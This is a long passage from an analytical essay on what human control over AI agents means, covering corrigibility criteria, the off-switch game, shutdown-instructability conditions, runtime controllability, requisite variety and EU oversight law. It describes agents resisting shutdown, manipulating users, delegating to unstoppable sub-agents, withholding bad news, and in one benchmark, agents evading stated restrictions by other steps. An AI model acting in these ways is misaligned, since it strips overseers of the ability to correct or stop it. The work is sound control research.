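When an agent accepts no orders once it has started, whether its owner controls it depends partly on how it would respond if the owner's reasons changed. If it would carry on as before, it fails the tracking test, even if it has always served the owner well. If it would notice the change and adapt, the owner can still redirect it, though not by giving it a command.

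This reply works only if the agent tracks what its owner actually wants. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it need only track what the owner has good reason to want, which does not usually change when the owner changes their mind. The agent could then overrule every order, as John's car did, and still track its owner's reasons perfectly. A wise guardian may treat a small child this way, and nobody would say the child was in control.

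Guidance control gives less support here than it seems to. The learner driver could not have made the car go right, but the same mind could notice a reason and act on it. When a machine is part of the mechanism, a person may notice a reason that the machine has not detected. The person then needs a way to convey it, most obviously a new instruction or a stop button.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that tracing fills this need. They say tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. But those people might take all their steps before the system starts. In an example based on van den Hoven's earlier work, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later cannot override the system may be responsible for a collision, even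 though they could not prevent it when it happened. Similarly, the drunk driver is to blame for the crash although she had lost control of the car. Tracing can therefore identify someone who should answer for an outcome without showing that they were in control at the time.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, avoid the problem by including intervention in their definition of control. They say people must be able to correct a system when it creates serious risks or departs from its goals. For instance, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system must be able to change the result. This definition is closer to what most people mean by control, but it gives up the main advantage of the 2018 account, because a correction has to arrive in time to make a difference.

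Under the 2018 account, the purchasing agent was probably not under meaningful human control at 10:05. Each order may have looked sound, so the agent may still have been tracking the company's proximal reasons, but it was no longer tracking a distal one, such as the aim of not overspending. Tracing requires someone who both understood how the agent could go wrong and accepted that they would have to answer for it. If the developer knew the risks but considered purchasing the customer's responsibility, and the supervisor expected to take the blame but did not know the risks, nobody met that requirement. Neither result depends on the fact that the supervisor could check only one order in five.

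## Control as the power to correct or shut down an agent

A system can respond well to human reasons and still give people no way to change its course. Many AI safety researchers therefore define control as the power to correct an agent or shut it down. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how well this would work if the machine could interfere with the switch.

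### Why an agent might resist

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

Suppose an agent has 100 orders to complete and scores one point for each. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it starts. Its expected score is 80 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch. An agent that picks the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch.

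An agent that plans ahead to maximise a score has a reason to resist shutdown whenever shutdown would lower that score. This is true even if nobody programmed the agent to preserve itself, contrary to what some people have argued. People can only find out whether a particular AI agent plans in this way by testing it.

An agent can also resist shutdown in subtle ways. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could ignore a user who ends the conversation and open a new chat window. It could also steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. An off switch doesn't protect against this, because the user never tries to use it.

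### Four criteria of corrigibility

Nate Soares and three colleagues gave the desired disposition a name in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Soares and colleagues set out four minimum criteria, which Carey and Everitt quote:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
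2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

The fourth criterion matters more as agents delegate work to other agents. Stopping a purchasing agent achieves little if it has already given its shopping list to ten other agents that will keep buying.

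One early idea for building such an agent was to reward it for being stopped. If the agent with 100 orders to go received 100 points whenever somebody switched it off, it would have nothing to gain by disabling the switch. Researchers call this utility indifference. The reward has to be exactly right, because an agent that received more points for a shutdown than for its work would try to get itself switched off.

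Carey and Everitt explain that even with the right compensating reward, an indifferent agent has no reason to maintain a stop button that it needs only during a shutdown, or to avoid creating other agents that nobody can stop. A later version, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for a possible stop order while ignoring its own influence on whether the order comes. This removes the incentive to create unstoppable agents, but gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. As of 2023, no algorithm met all four criteria.

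### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the agent's goal instead. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be negative, and it has three options:

- It can act without asking, which yields U.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
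- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the human knows which case it is, and so allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, waiting has an expected value of 8. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

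Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain is the smaller of what the robot expects to gain in the good cases (8 in the example) and what it expects to lose in the bad ones (4). The robot benefits because the human's choice carries information about U. Waiting to see whether lightning struck it would gain it nothing, because lightning is no more likely when the action is bad.

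Human error weakens the result. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if *e* is below one third. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for waiting to be better. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth 10, acting without asking is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

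Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not recognise a fault or respond to one sensibly.

They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The human is more likely to allow an action the better it is, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot's gain from waiting is

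Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting because the human does not choose at random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if the human overruled it at random.

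*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and a particular pattern of human error as unrealistic. It covers any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the game so that the human sends the robot messages about their own preferences. It repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

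Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want cannot pick a useful action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This suggests that the loss could be large for agents that can do almost anything on a computer.

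The most serious weakness is that the robot's willingness to wait depends on its own beliefs. If the robot is sure of beliefs that are wrong, it has little or no reason to wait for a human who sometimes errs, yet this is the robot that people most need to stop. Carey and Everitt make a similar point about agents that start with inaccurate assumptions about human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. If it could learn about U in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

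### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define control without assuming that the human is rational or that the agent wants to help. They consider a single decision about shutdown. H = 0 means the human asks the agent to shut down, and S = 0 means the agent and any agents it has created do shut down. U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as neutral, and I is everything the human knows when deciding. The human is in control if three conditions hold.

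**Obedience** requires that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, meaning that the agent would certainly shut down if the human asked it to. The "do" means we imagine setting the request ourselves, so the condition also covers requests the human would not in fact have made, and an agent that obeys only the requests it expects doesn't meet it.

**Vigilance** means that the human asks for shutdown (H = 0) whenever continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, given what they know (I). Formally, if E[U | I] < E[U(S = 0) | I], then H = 0, where U(S = 0) is how good the outcome would be if the agent shut down. The condition also allows the human to ask for shutdown when there is no need to.

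**Caution:** E[U(S = 0)] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down does not leave the human worse off than the neutral level.

The agent has to *ensure* vigilance, which means that it must not deceive or threaten the human, or withhold information, so that they fail to ask for a shutdown they need. Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable". They prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0:

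1. Divide the possible situations into those where continuing looks worse than stopping, on what the human knows, and all the others.
2. Where continuing looks worse, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The outcome is the same as shutting down.
3. In the other situations, the expected outcome is by definition at least as good as shutting down.
4. Averaging over all situations, E[U] is therefore at least E[U(S = 0)], and caution guarantees that this is at least 0.

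The proof is appealing largely because it does not assume that the human is good or that the agent means well. It covers only the agent's behaviour, so people could test for the three conditions without looking inside the agent. But the conditions also depend on the human, so the same agent might meet them under a careful supervisor but not under one who ignores its reports.

Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulation is broader than Carey and Everitt's. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions allow an agent to manipulate people about matters other than shutdown if it does enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

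### When must a vigilant human stop the agent?

A human with no information can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but then the agent never does any work. An invented example shows how much information the human needs to stay vigilant and still get work from the agent.

Running the agent gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Stopping it gives 0. A warning system catches a share *q* of the bad cases in time to prevent the loss, and it never raises a false alarm. The human stops the agent whenever a warning appears.

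The difficult decision comes when no warning appears. This happens in all the good cases, which have a probability of 0.9, and in the bad cases that the system misses, which have a probability of 0.1(1 − *q*). Letting the agent continue in all of these cases contributes

0.9 × 1 − 0.1(1 − *q*) × 20 = 0.9 − 2(1 − *q*)

to the expected value. This is positive only if *q* exceeds 0.55. Below that, a vigilant human must always stop the agent, even when nothing seems wrong.

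| Share of bad cases caught in time (*q*) | Expected value of running the agent unless warned | What vigilance requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.1 | Always stop |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Always stop |
| 0.55 | 0 | Stop on a warning; otherwise either choice |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | Stop on a warning |
| 1 | +0.9 | Stop on a warning |

At *q* = 0.5, an agent that obeys every order instantly may still do harm on average if its supervisor lets it run whenever there is no warning. Only one in 19 of the runs without a warning is bad, so the supervisor will usually feel that things are going well. But a bad run does 20 times as much harm as a good run does good, so these runs do net harm if more than one in 21 is bad.

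A warning counts towards *q* only if it comes in time. If an agent became twice as fast while its supervisor and alarms stayed the same, *q* would probably fall, and a supervisor who had been right to let it run might have to shut it down. An agent that hides bad news also lowers *q*, which is why people have so little control over an agent that is obedient but dishonest.

### Actions that nobody can undo

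So far, stopping the agent has cost nothing. Suppose the agent now starts each run by paying a deposit, and the human loses 5 if they stop it after that. Letting it run still gives +1 or −20, but stopping it now gives −5 instead of 0, so the agent fails the caution condition.

With *q* at 0.5, a vigilant human should previously have stopped every run. Now they should let the agent continue unless a warning appears, because continuing is slightly bad on average but stopping is much worse. The expected value is

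0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.05 × 5 = −0.35

The human loses on average even though the agent always obeys and the human makes the best choice every time. The mistake was letting the agent pay the deposit before anyone could refuse.

Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to close this loophole, in which an agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. An agent can become indispensable without intending to. For example, a company that gradually hands its stock records, supplier contacts and passwords to a purchasing agent may find after a year that it cannot switch the agent off without seriously harming its business.

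An agent can take some irreversible actions and still meet the condition. If it buys parts the company needs anyway, the company can keep them after a shutdown and be no worse off. The condition is also an average, so an agent could meet it despite a small risk of a terrible result if it is stopped halfway. Carey and Everitt suggest training agents to favour small or reversible effects, using methods that do not require the agent to know exactly what people value.

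Suddenly switching off some systems could do great damage. Carey and Everitt give the example of one that runs an electricity network. They think a proper shutdown should both end the agent's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. That may take longer than cutting the power, and the agent may have to cooperate.

### Stopping without being told

Obedience and vigilance require somebody to supervise the agent constantly, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore compare them with shutdown alignment, in which the agent stops when it should, whether or not anyone tells it to:

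if E[U | I] < E[U(S = 0) | I], then P(S = 0 | I) = 1

A cautious agent that is shutdown aligned is also beneficial, and the proof is almost the same. In the example without the deposit, an agent that recognised every bad case and stopped by itself would be worth 0.9 per run, even if its supervisor never received a warning. An agent that only obeyed orders would be worth 0 per run under a vigilant supervisor who received no warnings.

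A shutdown-aligned agent may still leave people with no control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot stops exactly when it should, but it would disobey even a user who simply wanted it to do as it was told.

A test from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner can be used to distinguish serving people well from being under their control. The test is whether the agent would still serve people well if they changed their minds. An agent passes for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee a pass. Making obedience to the new order part of the definition of control addresses the problem of a well-behaved system that nobody can redirect more clearly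 than the tracking condition does.

The two kinds of agent behave alike in some circumstances. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent must keep its human vigilant and obey their requests if it remains unsure of their values, reliably controls its own shutdown, and does not shut down every time. As in the off-switch game, the agent cannot work out for itself when to stop, so it has to listen to a human who can.

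### Can anyone build such an agent?

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that would work in theory, in which the agent pursues its task as well as it can, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human, so developers would need an accurate description of that to apply the algorithm directly. With such a description, they could tell the agent to maximise the human's good and would have much less need to correct the agent, but corrigibility is meant to protect people when the description is wrong.

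Carey and Everitt accept this and treat their conditions as a target for cruder methods. To support vigilance, developers could train agents to explain the consequences of their plans, have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or use tools that look inside a model for signs of lying. None of these is likely to make vigilance certain, as the definition requires, and Carey and Everitt leave open how close a method must come. Judging by the *q* example, the answer depends on the stakes, since increasing the loss from 20 to 200 would raise the threshold from 0.55 to 0.955.

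Obedience is the easiest condition to state without referring to human values, but the agent still has to understand what counts as shutting down. If it has passed its work to other agents, switching off the original may not stop that work.

### Five properties of a controllable system

Engineers can also make a stop order effective without relying on the agent's cooperation. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety requires "effective controllability", which they distinguish from alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human preferences and values. Alignment shapes what an agent usually does. Controllability is the ability of people with authority to halt, override, redirect or constrain the agent while it runs, without making it less useful the rest of the time. They list five properties:

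- **Authority:** orders have a clear ranking, and a safety order reliably beats the user's task or the agent's own plan.
- **Interruptibility:** a stop takes effect in time and ends the whole course of action. The agent cannot continue by another route or through another agent.
- **Runtime enforceability:** the system blocks forbidden actions as they happen and does not rely on training alone to discourage them.
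- **Persistence:** a restriction stays in force over long tasks and many exchanges, and later text cannot make the agent forget it.
- **Auditability:** the system records interventions so that people can check them afterwards.

To enforce these, Li and colleagues want a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools. If the purchasing agent tried to pay a supplier, the request would first pass through this layer, which could refuse it regardless of what the agent had concluded. They present this as a design to aim for and have not built it.

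The ControlBench benchmark tests how well existing agents yield to restrictions. It has 900 high-risk tasks, such as gathering information about an organisation's internal systems, each with a restriction that the agent should respect. Agents built with OpenClaw software and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model continued towards the forbidden result in 63 per cent of tasks. Adding publicly available safety instructions reduced this to 58 per cent, and a system that automatically chose the agent's skills reduced it to 59 per cent. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added some cautious language and then pursued the same result by other steps.

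Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for tricking AI models and kept those that posed a real conflict, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary office work. OpenAI has since released several newer models. Each restriction was part of the task description, so the test measures whether an agent follows the restrictions it reads, not whether an outside mechanism could stop an agent that ignores them. Li and colleagues recommend building such a mechanism.

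One argument for keeping the power to correct or shut down an agent, even if alignment improves, is that people need it when the agent's usual good behaviour is not enough or when they disagree about what good behaviour is. But these controls can block harmless work and introduce faults of their own. Those drawbacks may outweigh the benefit for an agent that only drafts emails, while the controls are easier to justify for one that can spend money or run code.

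### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. The phrase "meaningful control" comes from the weapons debate, but most of the code's provisions on control describe something like corrigibility.

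Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its AI models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways that people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The models also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). One clause, which Sizov quotes in Ukrainian in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (2026), forbids them to use deception, collusion or other means to escape human control such that authorised people or systems can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut them down.

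The code ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and BNN Bloomberg reports that any breach of the code counts as a failure. Counting breaches as failures addresses the incentive that makes an agent resist shutdown. If the agent with 100 orders to go scored nothing for orders it completed after disabling its off switch, it would have no reason to disable the switch.

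A written rule has this effect only if training makes the model follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the document was published. The company asked for public comments over six weeks. Woollacott reports that Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027.

### Whoever holds the switch

A fully obedient agent would help a thief who took control of it. Carey and Everitt's three conditions do not prevent this, because U measures what is good for the human who gives the orders. A fraudster's agent could obey every request, keep the fraudster well informed and be safe for the fraudster to switch off. The proof would then show that the agent benefits the fraudster, but not whether it harms the victims.

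Carey and Everitt agree that human control is not enough to make AI safe. They think designers must add constraints that reduce users' control, since users may make harmful requests. They would prefer agents to answer to a democratic process, but accept that it could also produce inappropriate requests. They add that controllable agents make it easier to hold designers and users responsible for what the agents do, since neither can so easily blame the machine.

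The objection is much stronger against a duty to carry out orders than against a duty to stop. An agent can refuse to help make a chemical weapon and still shut down when someone tells it to, and Microsoft's draft code requires both. A person who can only stop agents usually has far less power to do harm than one who can make them do anything. (The electricity network is an exception.)

This reply does not cover the power to alter an agent, which Soares and colleagues' first criterion also protects. Anyone who can retrain an agent can remove its refusals. Letting the agent decide which alterations to accept would bring back the original problem, because its judgement may be what needs correcting. People therefore have to decide who may alter an agent, and enforce that decision through law, company rules and computer security. Li and colleagues list deciding who has authority to interrupt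 or override a system among the challenges that stronger control creates. Making an agent impossible to correct would not remove the danger of misuse, since whoever trained it would already have chosen whom it served.

On Carey and Everitt's definition, the company had only partial control of the purchasing agent at 10:05. The agent was obedient if the three minutes between the order to stop and its effect were a technical delay, but not if it kept buying to clear its queue. The supervisor may have been vigilant, because no alarm had sounded and each order may have looked reasonable, though this depends on how many faults the alarm usually caught in time. Caution is the most doubtful condition, because stopping the agent could not recover some of the payments.

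## Control as reliably reaching one's own goals

People usually want to command an AI agent because they want something else, such as full shelves or lower costs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines control by what people can achieve. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because they cannot cook. On this view, control means control of one's own affairs. Direct command over an AI system is one way to get that control, but people might sometimes have it without direct command.

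On this definition, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. Goals that would come true anyway don't count, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. A lottery winner didn't control the outcome either, because they had no reliable way of winning. The degree of reliability required depends on the context.

The definition covers some losses of control that obedience would not prevent. For example, AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but it still takes courts a lot of work to check. A court that receives too many fakes can no longer do its job, even if every AI system involved obeyed its user, was ready to shut down on request, and gained no control over anything.

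### Four conditions

Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal, such as a person or a company, from the *system* it uses to reach the goal, such as staff, machines and procedures. An entity must meet four conditions to be in control.

Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can try another road, book a later flight or call off the trip. Each option means giving up a smaller goal to protect a larger one. A tourist who insists on the planned route may miss the flight and lose the holiday too.

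The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In 2018 an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona. It did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path, so detecting her did not lead to the right action.

The third condition is requisite variety, which means having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.

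Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. They need to be compatible only where they affect each other, so a delivery company has no reason to care whether a driver is learning the guitar. Parts can also keep each other from reaching their goals. Two booksellers on Amazon used repricing software that interacted until the price of one book passed $23 million, which nobody would pay.

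### Disturbances and responses

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In an invented example, a warehouse wants exactly 100 valves and orders 100, but the supplier sometimes sends 20 too few or 20 too many. A clerk has three possible responses, and the table gives the resulting stock.

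| Delivery | Buy 20 more | Do nothing | Send 20 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 too few | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 20 too many | 140 | 120 | 100 |

With all three responses, the clerk can always end up with 100 valves. If the supplier refuses returns, an excessive delivery leaves the clerk with at least 120 valves. A clerk who always responds the same way will end up with one of three different stock levels, depending on the delivery.

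In this table, the same response to different deliveries always produces different results. Whenever that is true, a controller with *m* responses to *n* disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *n*/*m*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses. K is buffering, the variety that the situation absorbs without any response. On a logarithmic scale where each doubling adds 1, eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two responses have a variety of 1. Without buffering, the variety of outcomes is at least 2, so at least four different outcomes remain. If buffering absorbs a variety of 1, there may be as few as two.

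Because of K, a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it usually manages to find food and avoid poisons. Similarly, a supervisor who can only stop an agent may have enough control if most of the agent's mistakes do no harm.

A system may also have a response available but not use it. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its *intrinsic* variety and what it will do its *effective* variety. A boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house through a blizzard, but the house will still be cold if the owner has capped the boiler's output to save fuel.

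### Why a late response does not count

Suppose the supplier accepts returns for one day and the clerk counts the valves on the second day. The clerk knows what to do and is willing to do it, but can no longer return the valves, which is the response in the last column of the table. Reaction time therefore helps determine how many responses a controller has.

Ashby's basic model in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) assumes that the controller finishes responding before the outcome starts to take shape, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Chin and colleagues describe a system that acts too slowly or too seldom as having insufficient variety in time. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours, even though it had its own aircraft. A large number of requests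 can also use up the time available to respond. An office that can easily answer one request for information may miss the legal deadline if 1,000 arrive together.

A controller that is too slow can sometimes compensate by getting its information earlier. In Ashby's example, a port is told by cable that a ship with a perishable cargo is coming. Without early information, a controller must correct errors after they appear. The thermostat of a heated water bath, for example, cannot detect somebody approaching with a cold flask, so it responds only once the water cools. Correcting the error afterwards works here because the water can be warm again in a few minutes, but it works much less well for payments that nobody can recover.

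### Delegating and simplifying

A person who cannot respond to every disturbance can delegate that work. Ashby describes a controller who chooses the target and a regulator that deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without having to deal with any disturbances. Similarly, a shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

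This is a strong argument that people could control their affairs through agents much faster than themselves. But it assumes that the agents will obey, since Ashby's controller is somebody "whom R must obey", where R is the regulator. Researchers on corrigibility are trying to secure that obedience. Adding automated overseers does not remove the assumption, because the overseers would have to obey too.

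Another approach is to reduce the number of disturbances or make them less urgent, so that the clerk doesn't need to be faster. The warehouse could buy only standard valves, from suppliers that allow 30 days for returns. It could also keep spare valves, so that a short delivery needs no immediate response.

Delegation can also leave people with fewer ways to respond. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 for its human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service on unusual cases got worse and it later began hiring people again. Individuals can also lose skills. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had used an AI assistant for fraction problems solved 57 per cent of the problems after losing access to it, compared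 with 73 per cent for people who had never had an assistant.

Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and taking it back when they do worse than whatever they replaced. This is sensible, but it works only if the organisation keeps enough skilled people to resume the work.

Keeping an agent aligned can also reduce variety. A company that limits its agent to approved suppliers prevents some bad purchases, but the agent will have no good response if all those suppliers run out of valves. Chin and colleagues see this as a trade-off that organisations have to keep adjusting.

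### In control of what, and who?

Chin and colleagues say an entity is in control of a goal if the goal is plausible and the entity has available to it a system with a high chance of achieving that goal. An entity can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is a step towards the other.

They illustrate this with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had ruptured only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but could probably have sailed on to New York. It ruptured five, and the crew lost control of the ship. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation could probably have got the passengers to New York alive. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late but still achieved the more important goals of surviving and reaching America.

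Control can also differ between the parties to the same event. If a delivery driver steals a lorry and its cargo, the driver may be fully in control of the theft while the company has lost control of the delivery. Whether anyone was in control therefore depends on whose goal is meant, and which one.

### Is more control over AI always better?

If command over AI is only a means, more of it is not necessarily better. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who in 2022 challenged the common assumption that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but complete control over another person is a form of slavery. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but thinks that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human might still symbolise something wrong. Because having no control over such a robot might also be dangerous,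 he would rather avoid building one without a very good reason.

Vacek replied in 2023 that people neither need nor want *complete* control over machines or each other. Considerable control is enough, and it is often acceptable even over people. For example, the head of a research project may insist that its members do the work properly, but has no say over their religion. This reply fits the goals definition because alignment matters only where the parties' goals overlap. Nyholm's worry also hardly applies to software that buys valves, since it does not resemble a person.

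### The well-served dependant

Defining control as getting what one wants might include people who are not in control. If an elderly man has everything he wants because his nephew runs the house, pays the bills and fills the fridge, it seems odd to say that the man controls his own affairs.

Chin and colleagues can answer this because they hold that control requires the ability to set and reset goals as well as reach them. If the nephew would ignore a request to sell the house, the man is not in control of that decision. If his supper arrives whatever he does, its arrival is a foregone conclusion and not something he controls. For the same reason, a person does not control a shutdown-aligned agent that stops whenever it should but takes no orders. Chin and colleagues also warn about AI systems that owners cannot redirect, perhaps because changing them costs too much or because they run on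 a blockchain where nobody can stop them.

The answer becomes less convincing if the nephew would carry out any new request but could stop helping at any time. The man can set, change and reach his goals as long as his nephew's goodwill lasts. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree if someone else *could* interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. Chin and colleagues could treat dependence on goodwill as a kind of unreliability. But they don't specify how reliable the help must be, and a nephew who has not refused a request in 20 years is more reliable than most machines.

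The objection is even harder to answer if the nephew gradually persuades his uncle to want less. The uncle then sets modest goals and achieves every one, so f(g, s) is always "yes". Chin and colleagues recognise that AI can change people's goals, and they count it as a loss of control when a new goal conflicts with a higher one. But if the higher goals change too, there is no conflict left to notice. Dennett's definition avoids this problem better because it requires that a controller could bring about *whichever* state they wanted. The goals definition would be stronger if it also covered goals that people might have set but didn't.

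This definition also doesn't determine who may correct an agent. Suppose a buyer tells the company's agent to find cheaper valves and a safety officer tells it to find better ones. Chin and colleagues' framework classifies the conflict as misalignment but gives neither person the right to overrule the other. Even a thief who took over the agent would count as being in control, so the definition must be paired with something like a legal right to control.

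People who can reset their goals also can't always correct the agent. A company that wants to change its purchasing policy could ignore the agent and hire a clerk, but this would work only if the agent stopped buying or the company could cut off the agent's money. People can therefore control their affairs without commanding an agent if they can work around it, but they need to be able to stop it once it can get in their way.

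At 10:05, the company had probably lost control of that morning's spending. Its loop was not detecting the fault, and after the alarm sounded, the agent took another 30 actions before the stop took effect. The company may still have been in control of its larger goal of keeping the warehouse stocked at an affordable cost, if it could absorb the lost payments and give the work to someone else.

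## Can people follow a fast agent while it works?

Several definitions of control depend on a person noticing a problem in time to act. Article 36 wants someone to consider each attack, and the ICRC wants a supervisor who can switch a weapon off in time. Chin and colleagues say a company has to detect errors before it can correct them. Carey and Everitt's concept of vigilance requires people to act only on what they know, but a supervisor who knows too little may have to stop the agent every time.

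Critics think no one can follow a fast agent while it works. One reason is that the agent takes 600 actions an hour and the purchasing supervisor can check only 120. Hiring four more supervisors would solve that problem. But critics also argue that people miss most of the faults in the actions they do check, and if they are right, the extra supervisors would not help much.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

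Article 14 of the EU's AI Act depends on people being able to follow an AI system while it works. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

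Article 14 doesn't limit how many actions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. It only requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. If an agent acts too fast for anyone to oversee it effectively, its provider may be in breach. But the provider could reply that limits built into the agent are themselves oversight measures, which the article allows.

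No court has had to choose between these readings, because the article does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026. In July the EU published a regulation postponing them, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply. Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will probably cover an agent that shortlists job applicants but not one that buys valves.

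Rules of this kind had critics before AI agents became common. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that many of these policies give people tasks that evidence suggests they cannot reliably perform, and that the policies may then reassure the public about flawed systems. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that overseers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available.

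### Earlier research on watching machines

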